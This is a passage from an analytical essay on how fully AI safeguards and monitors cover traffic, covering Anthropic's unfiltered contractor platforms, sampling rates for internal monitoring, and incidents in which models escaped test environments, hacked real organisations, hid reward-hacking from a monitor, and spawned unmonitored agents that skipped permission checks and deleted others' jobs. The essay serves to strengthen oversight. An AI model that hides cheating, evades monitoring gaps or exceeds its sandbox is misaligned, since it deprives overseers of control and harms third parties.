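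Such a setting is useful because testers need models without filters, and their alerts would make everyone else's hard to find. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, nearly two-thirds of what it flagged came from its own teams. The setting became a problem when traffic from 50,000 outsiders carried it too.

If the setting had turned off only the blocking, the filter would have acted as an offline monitor. The later search flagged 1,197 transcripts, or between three and four a day over the eleven months. The filters of the time might have flagged more or fewer, but even one alert a week from an outside contractor would have given someone reason to ask why the conversation hadn't been stopped. Blocking and the review of alerts failed together because one setting controlled both, even though they look like separate layers on a diagram.

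Anthropic's official exemptions were much narrower. Anthropic vetted the exempted customers and kept monitoring them. According to its May 2025 report, an exemption covered only certain actions of the filter, and Anthropic could turn the filter back on. The contractors had a broader exemption in practice, with no vetting by Anthropic and no alerts.

The people on the platforms were also unlikely to report the problem, because a missing filter doesn't inconvenience users the way a filter that blocks harmless questions does. The red-teamers were the most likely to notice that dangerous questions went through, but testers often work on deliberately unfiltered models, so they may have assumed that someone had turned the filter off on purpose.

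### Why the February report missed it

Anthropic had published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February, when the gap had been open for about nine months. The company wrote that it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally. For its more capable models, it relied on filters that it tested through red-teaming and a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report ways around them. It also fixed the jailbreaks it found, searched for widely available universal ones, vetted exempt users by hand and protected the models' weights (the files that make up a model) from theft.

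These measures deal with people who defeat the filter, abuse an approved exemption or steal the model. None of them would reveal a route that had no filter. A bug bounty on the service for customers could have run for years without a successful attack while the contractor platforms had no filter at all. The earlier report listed all the models but not all the ways people reached them. Anthropic said in August that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

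In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, it retroactively raised that February rating to low, The Next Web reports. It now rates the risk "low but not negligible", according to Clubic.

Two other ratings are easy to confuse with this one. The rating for novel weapons was already low in February, with substantial uncertainty, and it stayed low. The rating for misalignment, meaning harm from models that act against their developers' intentions, also rose from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, attributes that rise mainly to attacks that models carried out on real targets during cybersecurity tests, and the missing filter played no part in it.

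Raising the rating for February makes sense because the gap was open then. Keeping it higher after the gap closed is less obviously justified, but one reason to do so is that the discovery is evidence about the company's other safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same report describes AI agents that had run outside the company's monitoring.

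Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the document, thinks this is exactly the right worry. If someone told him they had got past the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them without a jailbreak. He also worries about how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect.

Readers can't tell from the labels how much the risk rose because, as Mowshowitz points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean that Anthropic's estimate doubled or grew a hundredfold. In IEC 61508, by contrast, moving down one safety integrity level raises the permitted failure rate tenfold.

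### The review of eleven months of transcripts

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them later. It ran Claude Sonnet 5, one of its language models, over every human turn from the affected period and instructed it to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff then read 92 of them.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
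|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None |
| Others, in deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, picked at random |
| Others, outside red-teaming | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find what Anthropic calls a handful of conversations with a potential dual use, meaning the information could be used for either legitimate work or a weapon.

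Because the search covered all the human turns and not a sample, it would almost certainly have flagged some contractors if dozens had openly asked for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence against a single case. If Sonnet 5 catches each harmful conversation independently with probability s (its sensitivity), the chance that it misses all of k such conversations is (1 − s)ᵏ. With a sensitivity of 90%, it would miss a single harmful conversation 10% of the time, but would miss all of three only 0.1% of the time. With a sensitivity of 50%, it would miss all three 12.5% of the time.

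Anthropic was in a good position to estimate s because its red-teamers had spent the same months deliberately making harmful requests. The share of their biological attacks that Sonnet 5 flagged would directly measure its sensitivity, at least for attacks of that kind. Without such a figure, it is hard to turn "no clearly concerning misuse" into a probability.

The search may well have missed some harmful conversations. It ran on what people typed, and a carefully worded question can look innocent until you read the answer. "High risk" also seems to have been a narrow category. Cunningham and colleagues' final filter flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, and at that rate 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags. The comparison is rough, since one transcript can contain many exchanges and the filter also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear topics. Anything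 Sonnet 5 judged suspicious but not high risk apparently went unread.

Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, although a real attempt at misuse could easily have gone unnoticed among them. According to Anthropic, somebody with bad intentions could have used a red-teaming job to get access, and a red-teamer who asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous looks like a person doing their job. If one of the 378 transcripts was a real attempt, staff had an 8% chance of reading it. Even if 34 had been real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have contained none of them about one time in twenty.

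### Sustained use and single answers

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks.

The company had used the same reasoning in 2025 to argue that isolated days of failure were tolerable. The reasoning is weaker here, because eleven months is long enough for almost any project. The remaining evidence is about how people used the platforms, and "mostly short" allows for exceptions. Even if 99% of the contractors held only short conversations, 500 contractors would have held longer ones.

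A person can also spread a long project over many short conversations. Anthropic argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days on the grounds that the steps in developing a biological weapon may each look harmless and be recognisable only when read together. A search that flags individual transcripts is poorly suited to finding such a series. Grouping the transcripts by contractor would test the sustained-use argument better.

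Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to the argument. He agrees that sustained use probably raises risk more than a single exchange does, but he argues that a group trying to build a weapon may be stuck on only one or a few problems, so one exchange could substantially change its prospects. His objection concerns Anthropic's view of weapons development in general, but it applies directly to a platform full of short conversations.

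Anthropic's 2025 report lends him some support. It describes the processes behind these weapons as prone to failure, requiring considerable knowledge and skill, and often containing "one or more bottleneck steps". A footnote lists how long an attacker would need access among the uncertainties the company would keep assessing.

An invented example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A skilled group has a 90% chance at nine of the steps and a 1% chance at the tenth, so its overall chance is about 0.4%. If one answer raises the tenth step to 50%, the overall chance becomes 19%, about fifty times higher. A novice with a 10% chance at every step has an overall chance of one in ten billion. The same answer raises that to five in ten billion, which is still negligible.

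The sustained-use argument is therefore convincing for novices, who need help with everything, and weak for people who lack only a fact, which a single answer can supply. It is stronger for people who lack laboratory practice, because each failed attempt raises new questions. Anthropic also argued that a single exchange is unlikely to help much because the model has poor strategic judgement. Mowshowitz replies that this assumes the attacker lacks a strategy, when they might instead lack a technique or a specific piece of knowledge.

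If Mowshowitz is right, the few dual-use conversations deserve more attention than the fact that the rest were short. Anthropic's conclusion may well be correct anyway, because very few people want to build such weapons and the search found no obvious attempt. Both are better evidence for it than the length of the conversations. Mowshowitz himself accepts a rating of low but not negligible for now.

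### Contractors with an API key

In April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic to a separate problem. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key, a code that gives access to a company's models, and were using models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without blocking filters for biology. Mythos Preview was then among Anthropic's most capable models and was not open to the public.

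Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have been working on biological weapons. He worries more about distillation, which means training another model on the answers to copy some of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

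The 90 minutes were less than half a percent of the two weeks in which the contractors could reach Mythos Preview. Almost all the exposure came before Anthropic knew about it, as when a valve jams and nobody notices until the next test. A developer that measured only its response time would record an excellent result because that measure leaves out the time before discovery.

Because the platforms had no filter, the vendors' vetting was the main barrier to misuse. In this incident, several people who had passed that vetting broke the rules for weeks, and Anthropic learned of it only through an outsider.

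### Coverage of the routes on the list

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that Anthropic's customers had ten billion exchanges with its models during the eleven months and that the filter checked all of them. Coverage computed over the customer routes would be 100%. Adding the 133 million contractor exchanges to the total would lower it to 98.7%. In general,

true coverage = coverage on the listed routes × the listed routes' share of all traffic.

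A developer learns nothing about the second factor by measuring the first, however precisely. Improving the filter, testing it more often or keeping it running without interruption would not extend it to the contractor platforms.

The corrected coverage figure of 98.7% still looks good, but the filter did not run for 50,000 people. If dangerous requests were ten times as common on their platforms as elsewhere, about 12% of all dangerous requests would have gone unfiltered. Whether they were that common depends on whether flagged transcripts from Anthropic's teams and red-teaming count as dangerous. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts, but only 62 came from other sources. Running the same search on customer traffic would give a rate for comparison.

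The total can reveal a forgotten route only if it comes from a source independent of the list, such as a count of everything the models generate. Outsiders might also think of routes the company has overlooked. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the risk reports but had not requested one for the August report.

Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that rivals' filters cover every route, since Anthropic also had nothing to report in February.

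## Monitors that read only part of the traffic

Sampling deliberately leaves a gap in monitoring to save money, whereas Anthropic left the contractor platforms unmonitored unintentionally. The remaining protection depends largely on how many harmful acts someone commits, because a monitor that will probably miss a single act may still catch at least one of a thousand.

### The chance of catching at least one harmful act

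Suppose a monitor reads a random share p of all actions and recognises a share s of the harmful ones it reads. It catches any given harmful act with probability p × s. If someone commits n harmful acts and each has its own chance of entering the sample, the monitor misses all of them with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. The chance that it catches at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

The next table gives this chance for a monitor that recognises every harmful act it reads, so that s is 1.

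| Harmful acts | 0.02% read | 0.2% read | 5% read | 25% read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 40% | 94% |
| 100 | 2% | 18% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a rate of 0.2%, the first act to come to light is on average the 500th.

If a monitor reads 0.2% of actions, lowering its sensitivity, s, from 100% to 50% reduces the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 harmful acts from 86% to 63%. The chance of catching a single harmful act is p times s, so raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% increases it by a tenth, while reading twice as many actions doubles it.

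The formula assumes the acts are sampled independently, which depends on what the developer samples. If the monitor picks whole conversations, a hundred harmful acts in one conversation enter the sample together or not at all. The chance of catching any of them is then at most 0.2%, instead of the 18% the formula gives. But the monitor also reads the acts in context, which may make them easier to recognise.

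Recognition can fail in the same all-or-nothing way. Suppose the monitor always recognises the kinds of act that make up half of all harmful acts, and never recognises the rest. Its sensitivity is still 50%. But if someone commits 1,000 acts of a single kind, the chance of catching at least one is 43% rather than 63%, and more acts of that kind cannot raise it above 50%.

### What a sample can measure

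If a service has a million conversations a month and a monitor reads a random 0.2% of them, it reads 2,000. If 1% of conversations involve mild misuse, the sample will contain about 20 of these, and the developer's estimate of the rate will usually fall between 0.6% and 1.4%. That is accurate enough to notice if the rate triples after an update.

The same sample gives little reassurance about rare harms. Suppose the monitor finds no help with weapons in its 2,000 conversations. The true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, which would mean 1,500 conversations containing such help in the month. At that rate, a sample of 2,000 has a 5% chance of including none of them.

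A developer can get more from the same amount of reading by concentrating it where harm is most likely. Suppose 10,000 of a million actions could do serious damage, for example by changing files on a shared server, and these include 80% of the harmful acts. If a monitor reads 5,000 actions chosen at random from the million, it has a 0.5% chance of reading any given harmful act. If it instead reads 4,000 of the risky actions and 1,000 of the others, the average chance rises to 32%.

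The improvement depends on how well the developer judges which actions are dangerous. If all the harmful acts were among the actions it thought safe, the monitor would have a 0.1% chance of reading each one, a fifth of the chance under uniform sampling.

### Catching a pattern too late

Suppose an agent makes ten small unauthorised payments a day and a perfect monitor reads 0.2% of its actions. On average, the monitor first catches a payment after about 50 days. If a person reads the report a week later, the agent will have made another 70 payments. The company has lost some money, but it can stop the agent and perhaps recover part of the loss.

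An offline monitor can't undo an irreversible act, but it can still help if it catches the preparations. Suppose an attack takes 200 recognisable steps spread evenly over two days, and a person sees each report a day after the step it concerns. Only the first 100 steps leave enough time to respond, so n in the formula is 100. The chance of stopping the attack is 18% at a sampling rate of 0.2%, and 99.4% at 5%. If reports took three days to reach a person, the chance would be zero at any sampling rate.

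### When random inspection deters

Sampling can also prevent acts that the monitor never reads, because people may behave better if they think somebody might check. Suppose a train ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. If inspectors check one passenger in twenty, someone who never buys a ticket pays €3 in fines per journey on average, the same as the fare. With more frequent checks, a passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket. In general, inspection deters when

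chance of being caught × penalty > gain.

*Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1968), built a theory of law enforcement on this kind of calculation. The theory implies that an authority can inspect rarely if the penalty is heavy enough. If a monitor reads 0.2% of actions, the penalty for a single act would have to exceed 500 times the gain to deter it.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of audits in a field experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Engineers later estimated what each road had cost, partly by digging samples out of it, and Olken compared their estimates with the officials' accounts.

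Audits that were certain to happen reduced the share of missing money by about eight percentage points, but roughly a fifth of the spending in the audited villages was still missing. Officials there also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some of the abuse may have shifted to a form that auditors were less likely to object to.

The experiment shows that inspection can deter corruption even where it is common, but it is weak evidence for sampling AI traffic. Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100%, so his result can't show what effect a 0.2% rate would have. Villages with the usual 4% chance lost more money than those certain to be audited, which suggests that rare audits with uncertain penalties had not been enough. A partial reduction is also more useful against theft, where any reduction saves money, than against an act that must not happen even once.

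The officials also risked losing their jobs and reputations in places where they would continue to live. A user who signed up under a false name loses little when a company closes the account. Someone planning a mass killing may expect to die or go to prison anyway, in which case the threat of discovery deters them only if it makes the plan less likely to succeed.

It is less clear what would count as a penalty for an AI model. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but this deters the model only if it foresees the penalty and acts to avoid it. Such a model might also have a reason to hide what it does. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat on its tasks for a higher score. On a set of impossible coding tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the instructions described the exercise as a test for cheating. But when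 told that somebody would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or interfere with the monitor. Announcing an inspection can therefore lead to concealment as well as restraint, though Anthropic produced this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how ordinary models respond.

### The 0.1% that OpenAI did not read

In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. It read everything the coding agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI sent the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes.

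OpenAI explained that the unread 0.1% came mainly from bespoke or local setups. A random 0.1% would hardly have mattered, because one harmful act would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going unread, and two would have had a one-in-a-million chance of both going unread. But if the monitor has no connection to a particular setup, p is zero there, and the sampling formula gives a zero chance of detection however many harmful acts an agent commits. Randomly sampling just 0.2% of the same setup's traffic would give an 86% chance of catching at least one of a thousand harmful acts, if the monitor recognised every harmful act it read.

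The gap-share formula from the section on part-time safeguards can show roughly how much this could matter. If harmful acts were 50 times as common in the unread setups as in the rest of the traffic, the unread 0.1% would contain 4.8% of all harmful acts. If they were ten times as common, it would contain about 1%. These ratios are only illustrations, because OpenAI has given no figure. People who build their own setups may do more unusual work, or they may just prefer different tools.

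Mowshowitz, writing about Anthropic, argues that a developer should never put any output beyond its monitor's reach. He would give every output, however harmless it seemed, a small random chance of review. This adds little work because the rate can be very low. However, it requires a connection to every setup, which OpenAI lacked for its last 0.1%.

The 99.9% is also a share of internal coding traffic only, so it doesn't cover models in tests or in training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In a letter to Anthropic, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged that one of its teams noticed in late May that the models were communicating without authorisation, but that nobody escalated the matter (Casar, 2026). A developer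 can read all its traffic and still respond late if the people who notice a problem don't recognise its importance.

### From full reading to one part in 5,000

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gave different sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic. The rates below come from Mowshowitz's condensed version of the passage and match the table in the security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. "Agent software" here means a program that lets a model run commands and use other tools.

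| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | The model's output | All |
| Answers with written reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| Actions that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
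| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads both prompt and output also checks everything that the output-only monitor flags. According to the blog, about half of the text from agent software reaches this fuller monitor at some point. The monitoring covers most internal users but leaves out some non-coding uses, though Anthropic logs most of that traffic.

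Anthropic read all of one kind of traffic and 0.02% of another, a 5,000-fold difference, so no single coverage figure could describe this system. The rates are highest for common agent software and for actions that could do damage, which is sensible if Anthropic has classified its traffic correctly. A harmful act in the category read at 0.2% will almost certainly go unread unless the agent repeats it hundreds of times.

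After the monitor reads the traffic, a second stage discards false alarms, and Anthropic's researchers then read about 50 records of agents' work each week. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold. Without it, if nearly all the flags were false, the researchers would have to read about 9,000 records a week. But Mowshowitz also reports that in two cases the second stage discarded most of the harmful records that the monitor had correctly flagged.

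The losses at each stage compound. If the monitor flags 90% of the harmful acts it reads and the second stage keeps 40% of those, the effective sensitivity is 36%. A single harmful act in the category sampled at 25% then has a 9% chance of reaching a researcher. A developer that published only the 25% sampling rate would make its protection look nearly three times as good as it is.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* acknowledges that the company's monitoring misses some agent activity in ways that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. Anthropic withheld the details from the public version. The sampling formula is too optimistic for predictable gaps, because it assumes that harmful acts are no more likely in unread traffic than in read traffic. To look for such weaknesses, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and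 March attacking the monitoring system. The report notes that this work revealed several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed for months

Developers test a model's hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three such exercises Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The models also ran without the usual filters and monitoring.

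Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 runs and had found all three cases by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it "went undetected for roughly three months", as Casar put it. He added that nothing in Anthropic's reply to his questions suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. By late July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the incidents.

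The evidence was in the transcripts all along. Anthropic found it within a day of looking, so the three-month delay came from how little of this traffic it had read, not from any difficulty in recognising what had happened.

It is uncertain how much of the traffic Anthropic had been reading. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the cyber incidents behind the company's higher misalignment rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. But the blog doesn't specify which incidents it means, and it attributes the higher rating mainly to a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. The August post in which Anthropic acknowledged reviewing only a sample doesn't give the rate, but says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time.

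If the 0.2% figure is right, it is unsurprising that the monitor raised no alarm. The four known break-ins, including one that Anthropic found later, happened in seven runs. A monitor that read 0.2% of whole runs, picked at random, would have had a 1.4% chance of reading any of those seven.

Sampling single actions would have given a better chance of detection. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company over about 150 actions. If a monitor had read 0.2% of them and recognised half of those it read, it would have had a 14% chance of flagging at least one. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in three other runs. If those attacks were equally long, the chance of flagging at least one action across all four runs would have been about 46%.

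The fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says its July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. It found them in August, about seven months after the break-in, while collecting material for METR. The July search covered only the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, so it left out connected tests that the company thought were offline. As with the contractor platforms, even a thorough reading of the included runs could not reveal break-ins in the runs left out.

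Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests, training and agent activity. An initial scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. It covered far more material than the first search, but Claude reviewed only about 2% of it, so the result also depends on whether the initial scan missed any incidents.

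### How well the monitors would have recognised the break-ins

Reading all the traffic might not have been enough. Anthropic tested its existing safeguards on the records of the first three incidents. The auto-mode classifier in the next table is a filter in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that checks each action before the agent takes it.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
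|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber filters | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session |
| Auto-mode classifier, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model had described the harm |

The cyber filters look best because they block hacking exercises in general. They reacted to the instructions before the models did anything wrong, and they would have stopped a properly sealed test too. For that reason, Anthropic doesn't use them or the auto-mode classifier in such tests. It did find that newer monitors, built specifically to detect attempts to leave a test environment, did so reliably.

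The offline monitor's result for Mythos 5 shows a limit of the sampling formula. For a monitor that reads every action with a sensitivity of 1%, the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one flag in a run of 460 actions. Anthropic still concluded that the monitor would probably not have flagged the incident. A few isolated flags may look like false alarms, which the second stage is meant to discard. When Anthropic showed the monitor the actions and their results without the model's written reasoning, the share it flagged rose to about 50%.

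The Mythos 5 incident also shows how little time a monitor may have. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, where it remained for about an hour until PyPI's own security system removed it. In that hour, 15 real systems installed and ran the package. An alert sent to a reviewer 30 minutes after the upload would have arrived with half the hour gone. But before the upload, the model had made several failed attempts to get a phone number and an email address for its PyPI account. Monitoring those steps as they happened would have given Anthropic a chance to prevent the upload.

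The threat of inspection would probably not have deterred the models, because in most of the runs they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. A clear prohibition sometimes worked without any threat. When Anthropic replayed moments from the Opus 4.7 attack, the model went on to interact with the real company's site in about 69% of replays. With a notice on the site prohibiting access, the share fell to about 23%, and nearly all of those interactions were read-only. A firmer note in the instructions reduced the share to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to stop and gave up only when Anthropic supplied unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

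### The agent that deleted other people's work

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use the company was neither logging nor monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) that held very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs that people had running on the cluster.

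Anthropic found out from the deletion itself rather than from a monitor, because missing jobs are hard to overlook. If the agent had instead made a small change to someone's data, the change might have gone unnoticed.

The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. In the cyber incidents, by contrast, almost nobody had read the transcripts at the time, but the company still had them and could search them months later. Storing a record costs much less than having a capable model read it, so a developer that can afford to read only 0.2% of its traffic can still log all of it and return to the unread part when it learns what to look for.

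The incident also shows that counting people is a poor way to measure coverage. One unmonitored employee started an agent, which started others, and none of these agents were monitored. If a company monitors 99% of its employees but the other 1% run many agents, far more than 1% of activity can go unmonitored.

### Changes after the summer of 2026

Anthropic moved part of its monitoring from after the event to before it. The blocking classifier described in the background section now runs in Anthropic's internal cyber tests, which the company had paused while it built the classifier. Anthropic also deployed a similar classifier in the higher-risk environments where it trains models by trial and error. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained closed until staff could review them or an updated classifier was ready.

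Anthropic drew up practices for outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and asked each partner to commit to them. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. Prompts should state what the model may and may not do, not just that it has no internet connection. A monitor should continuously follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. This continuous monitoring replaces sampling in the kind of test where the break-ins happened.

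Anthropic also runs an offline monitor on its internal traffic, with instructions aimed at incidents like these. METR has agreed to investigate the four break-ins independently over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. Anthropic has since introduced blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents in the job-deletion case from skipping permission checks. However, Mowshowitz quotes the company as admitting that its offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on its most sensitive clusters.

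OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of the Hugging Face incident in response. According to Casar, it also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, described in the background section, also covers outside customers, who were not included in the 99.9% figure.

Anthropic's latest description of its monitoring coverage is less exact than the rates it published two weeks earlier. On 31 August it wrote that it had expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", but it gave no sampling rate, so readers can't calculate from this statement the chance that a harmful act would be detected.

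## How to measure uptime and coverage

When Anthropic wrote that its monitoring now covered most other forms of internal agent use, it was counting kinds of use. A kind that produces ten records a month counts as much as one that produces ten million, so the statement could be true whether the monitor reads nearly all records or relatively few. Every coverage figure depends on what the developer counts, so two accurate figures for the same safeguard can differ widely.

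### One service, six figures

A hypothetical service answers 10 million requests over 30 days, with steady traffic around the clock. Its main route, a website and phone app, carries 99% of the requests, and the filter there is down for three hours. A partner route, through which another company's software uses the model, carries the other 1% and has no filter. One in 100,000 requests on the main route is dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 on the partner route, so the main route receives about 99 dangerous requests and the partner route 10. The main route has 100,000 accounts, of which 4,000 send requests during the outage, and the partner route has 500 accounts.

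| What the developer counts | Covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the main route | 717 of 720 | 99.6% |
| Requests | 9,858,750 of 10,000,000 | 98.6% |
| Accounts that never lacked the filter while in use | 96,000 of 100,500 | 95.5% |
| Dangerous requests | 98.6 of 109 | 90% |
| Routes | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Hours in which every route had a working filter | 0 of 720 | 0% |

The longest gap is 30 days, because the partner route has no filter for the whole period.

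Uptime is the easiest figure to get, since the filter's status record provides it. The partner route has no filter and therefore no downtime to record, so it doesn't affect the 99.6%. Averaging the two routes would give 49.8%, which isn't accurate for either route.

Counting requests includes the partner route and gives more weight to an outage at a busy hour. But it treats all requests as equal, which is a poor assumption when some start long jobs. Suppose each partner request starts an agent that takes 50 actions, while each request on the main route gets one answer. The total is then 14.9 million actions and answers, of which the filter checks only 66%.

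The number of accounts affected shows how many customers could have used the model unfiltered, but it counts the 4,000 accounts that had at most three hours of unfiltered access the same as the 500 that had a month. It also may not match the number of people, since one thief may hold twenty accounts and a whole company may share one.

Route coverage depends on how finely the developer divides the service into routes. Counting the website and the app separately would raise coverage from 50% to 67% without changing the protection. The percentage is therefore of little use, but the list of routes is essential because it shows which route has no filter.

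Coverage of dangerous requests is one minus the gap share, so it is the figure closest to the actual risk and the only one in the table that the developer cannot count directly. If dangerous requests were no more common on the partner route than elsewhere, coverage would be 98.6%. If they were 50 times as common, it would be 66%, and at 100 times, just under half.

### Estimating the dangerous share

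A developer that kept the partner route's records can run the filter over them afterwards and compare the share of requests it flags with the share flagged on the main route. The filter will miss some dangerous requests, but if it misses the same fraction of them on both routes, the ratio between the two shares stays the same.

False alarms distort the comparison more. Suppose the filter also flags 0.05% of harmless requests, about the share of all traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged. It then flags roughly 5,050 requests on the main route and 60 on the partner route. Most flags on both routes are false, so flags are only 1.2 times as common on the partner route, even though dangerous requests are ten times as common there. A developer that compared the raw flag rates would conclude that the partner route was ordinary. Staff have to read the flagged requests and compare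 only the real cases.

Even then, ten real cases are too few for a precise estimate. At the usual 95% confidence level, they are consistent with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 a month, which puts coverage of dangerous requests between 84% and 95%. The developer should report that range and the number of cases behind it, instead of only the 90% figure.

### A list of every route to the model

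The checks begin with a list of every way a request can reach the model. Product teams can list only the routes they know about, so engineers would do better to start from the servers that run the model. They would find every program that can send those servers a request and every access key that permits one, then trace who uses each.

For each route, the list should show who has access, which safeguards should act there, who approved any exemption and when that exemption ends. It should also include every setting that can turn a safeguard off, because such a setting can create an unfiltered route inside a filtered one, as Anthropic's internal-use setting did on its contractor platforms.

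The list of combinations grows quickly when a company offers several models with different levels of safeguards. Two routes, three models and two levels make twelve combinations, and a filter may be missing from only one of them. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls can make the list easier to maintain by reducing the number of combinations that can arise by accident.

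### Test requests that a working filter must block

Services often check that a program is running by having it send a regular signal, called a heartbeat. A filter can keep sending heartbeats while blocking nothing, because an update may have set its threshold so high that no answer reaches it, or the service may have stopped waiting for the filter's results. The partner route has no filter, so no heartbeat is expected there and its absence doesn't set off an alarm.

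A test request is a harmless request that a working filter must block. The tester sends it through each route, as a user would, to check the blocking itself. Antivirus companies have long offered a similar test with the EICAR test file, a short, harmless file that their programs treat as a virus so that customers can check their protection.

A fixed code phrase can show that the filter is connected and that the service acts on its output. But a simple text-matching rule may catch the phrase even when the classifier behind it has failed, so the tester also needs requests that resemble real attacks but whose answers would be useless to an attacker. When Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 was blocking almost all biology questions, an ordinary biology exam question might have worked for this test.

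When a filter is off, the model may still refuse a test request because of its training, which makes the filter appear to have worked. The tester can avoid this mistake by choosing requests that the model would answer but the filter should block, and by checking that the filter recorded the block.

| Did the answer arrive? | Did the filter record an alert? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The filter works for this request on this route |
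| No | No | The model refused, the route is broken, or alerts are going missing |
| Yes | Yes | The filter is recording but not blocking |
| Yes | No | The filter is absent, switched off or missed the request |

A few ordinary questions should go through each route as well. A route that returns nothing but errors would otherwise pass every test.

Test requests should come from accounts like those of real users. If a test account has a special setting, its results apply only to accounts with that setting. To keep the filter from treating test requests differently, the developer can record them in a separate list and remove their alerts from its statistics afterwards.

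The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both individually and in combination, since parts that each work properly can still leave a weakness together. For example, a filter may take four seconds to judge a long answer, while the service waits only three seconds before releasing it. Both work as designed, but the user receives the answer before the filter flags it. Only an end-to-end test would reveal the problem.

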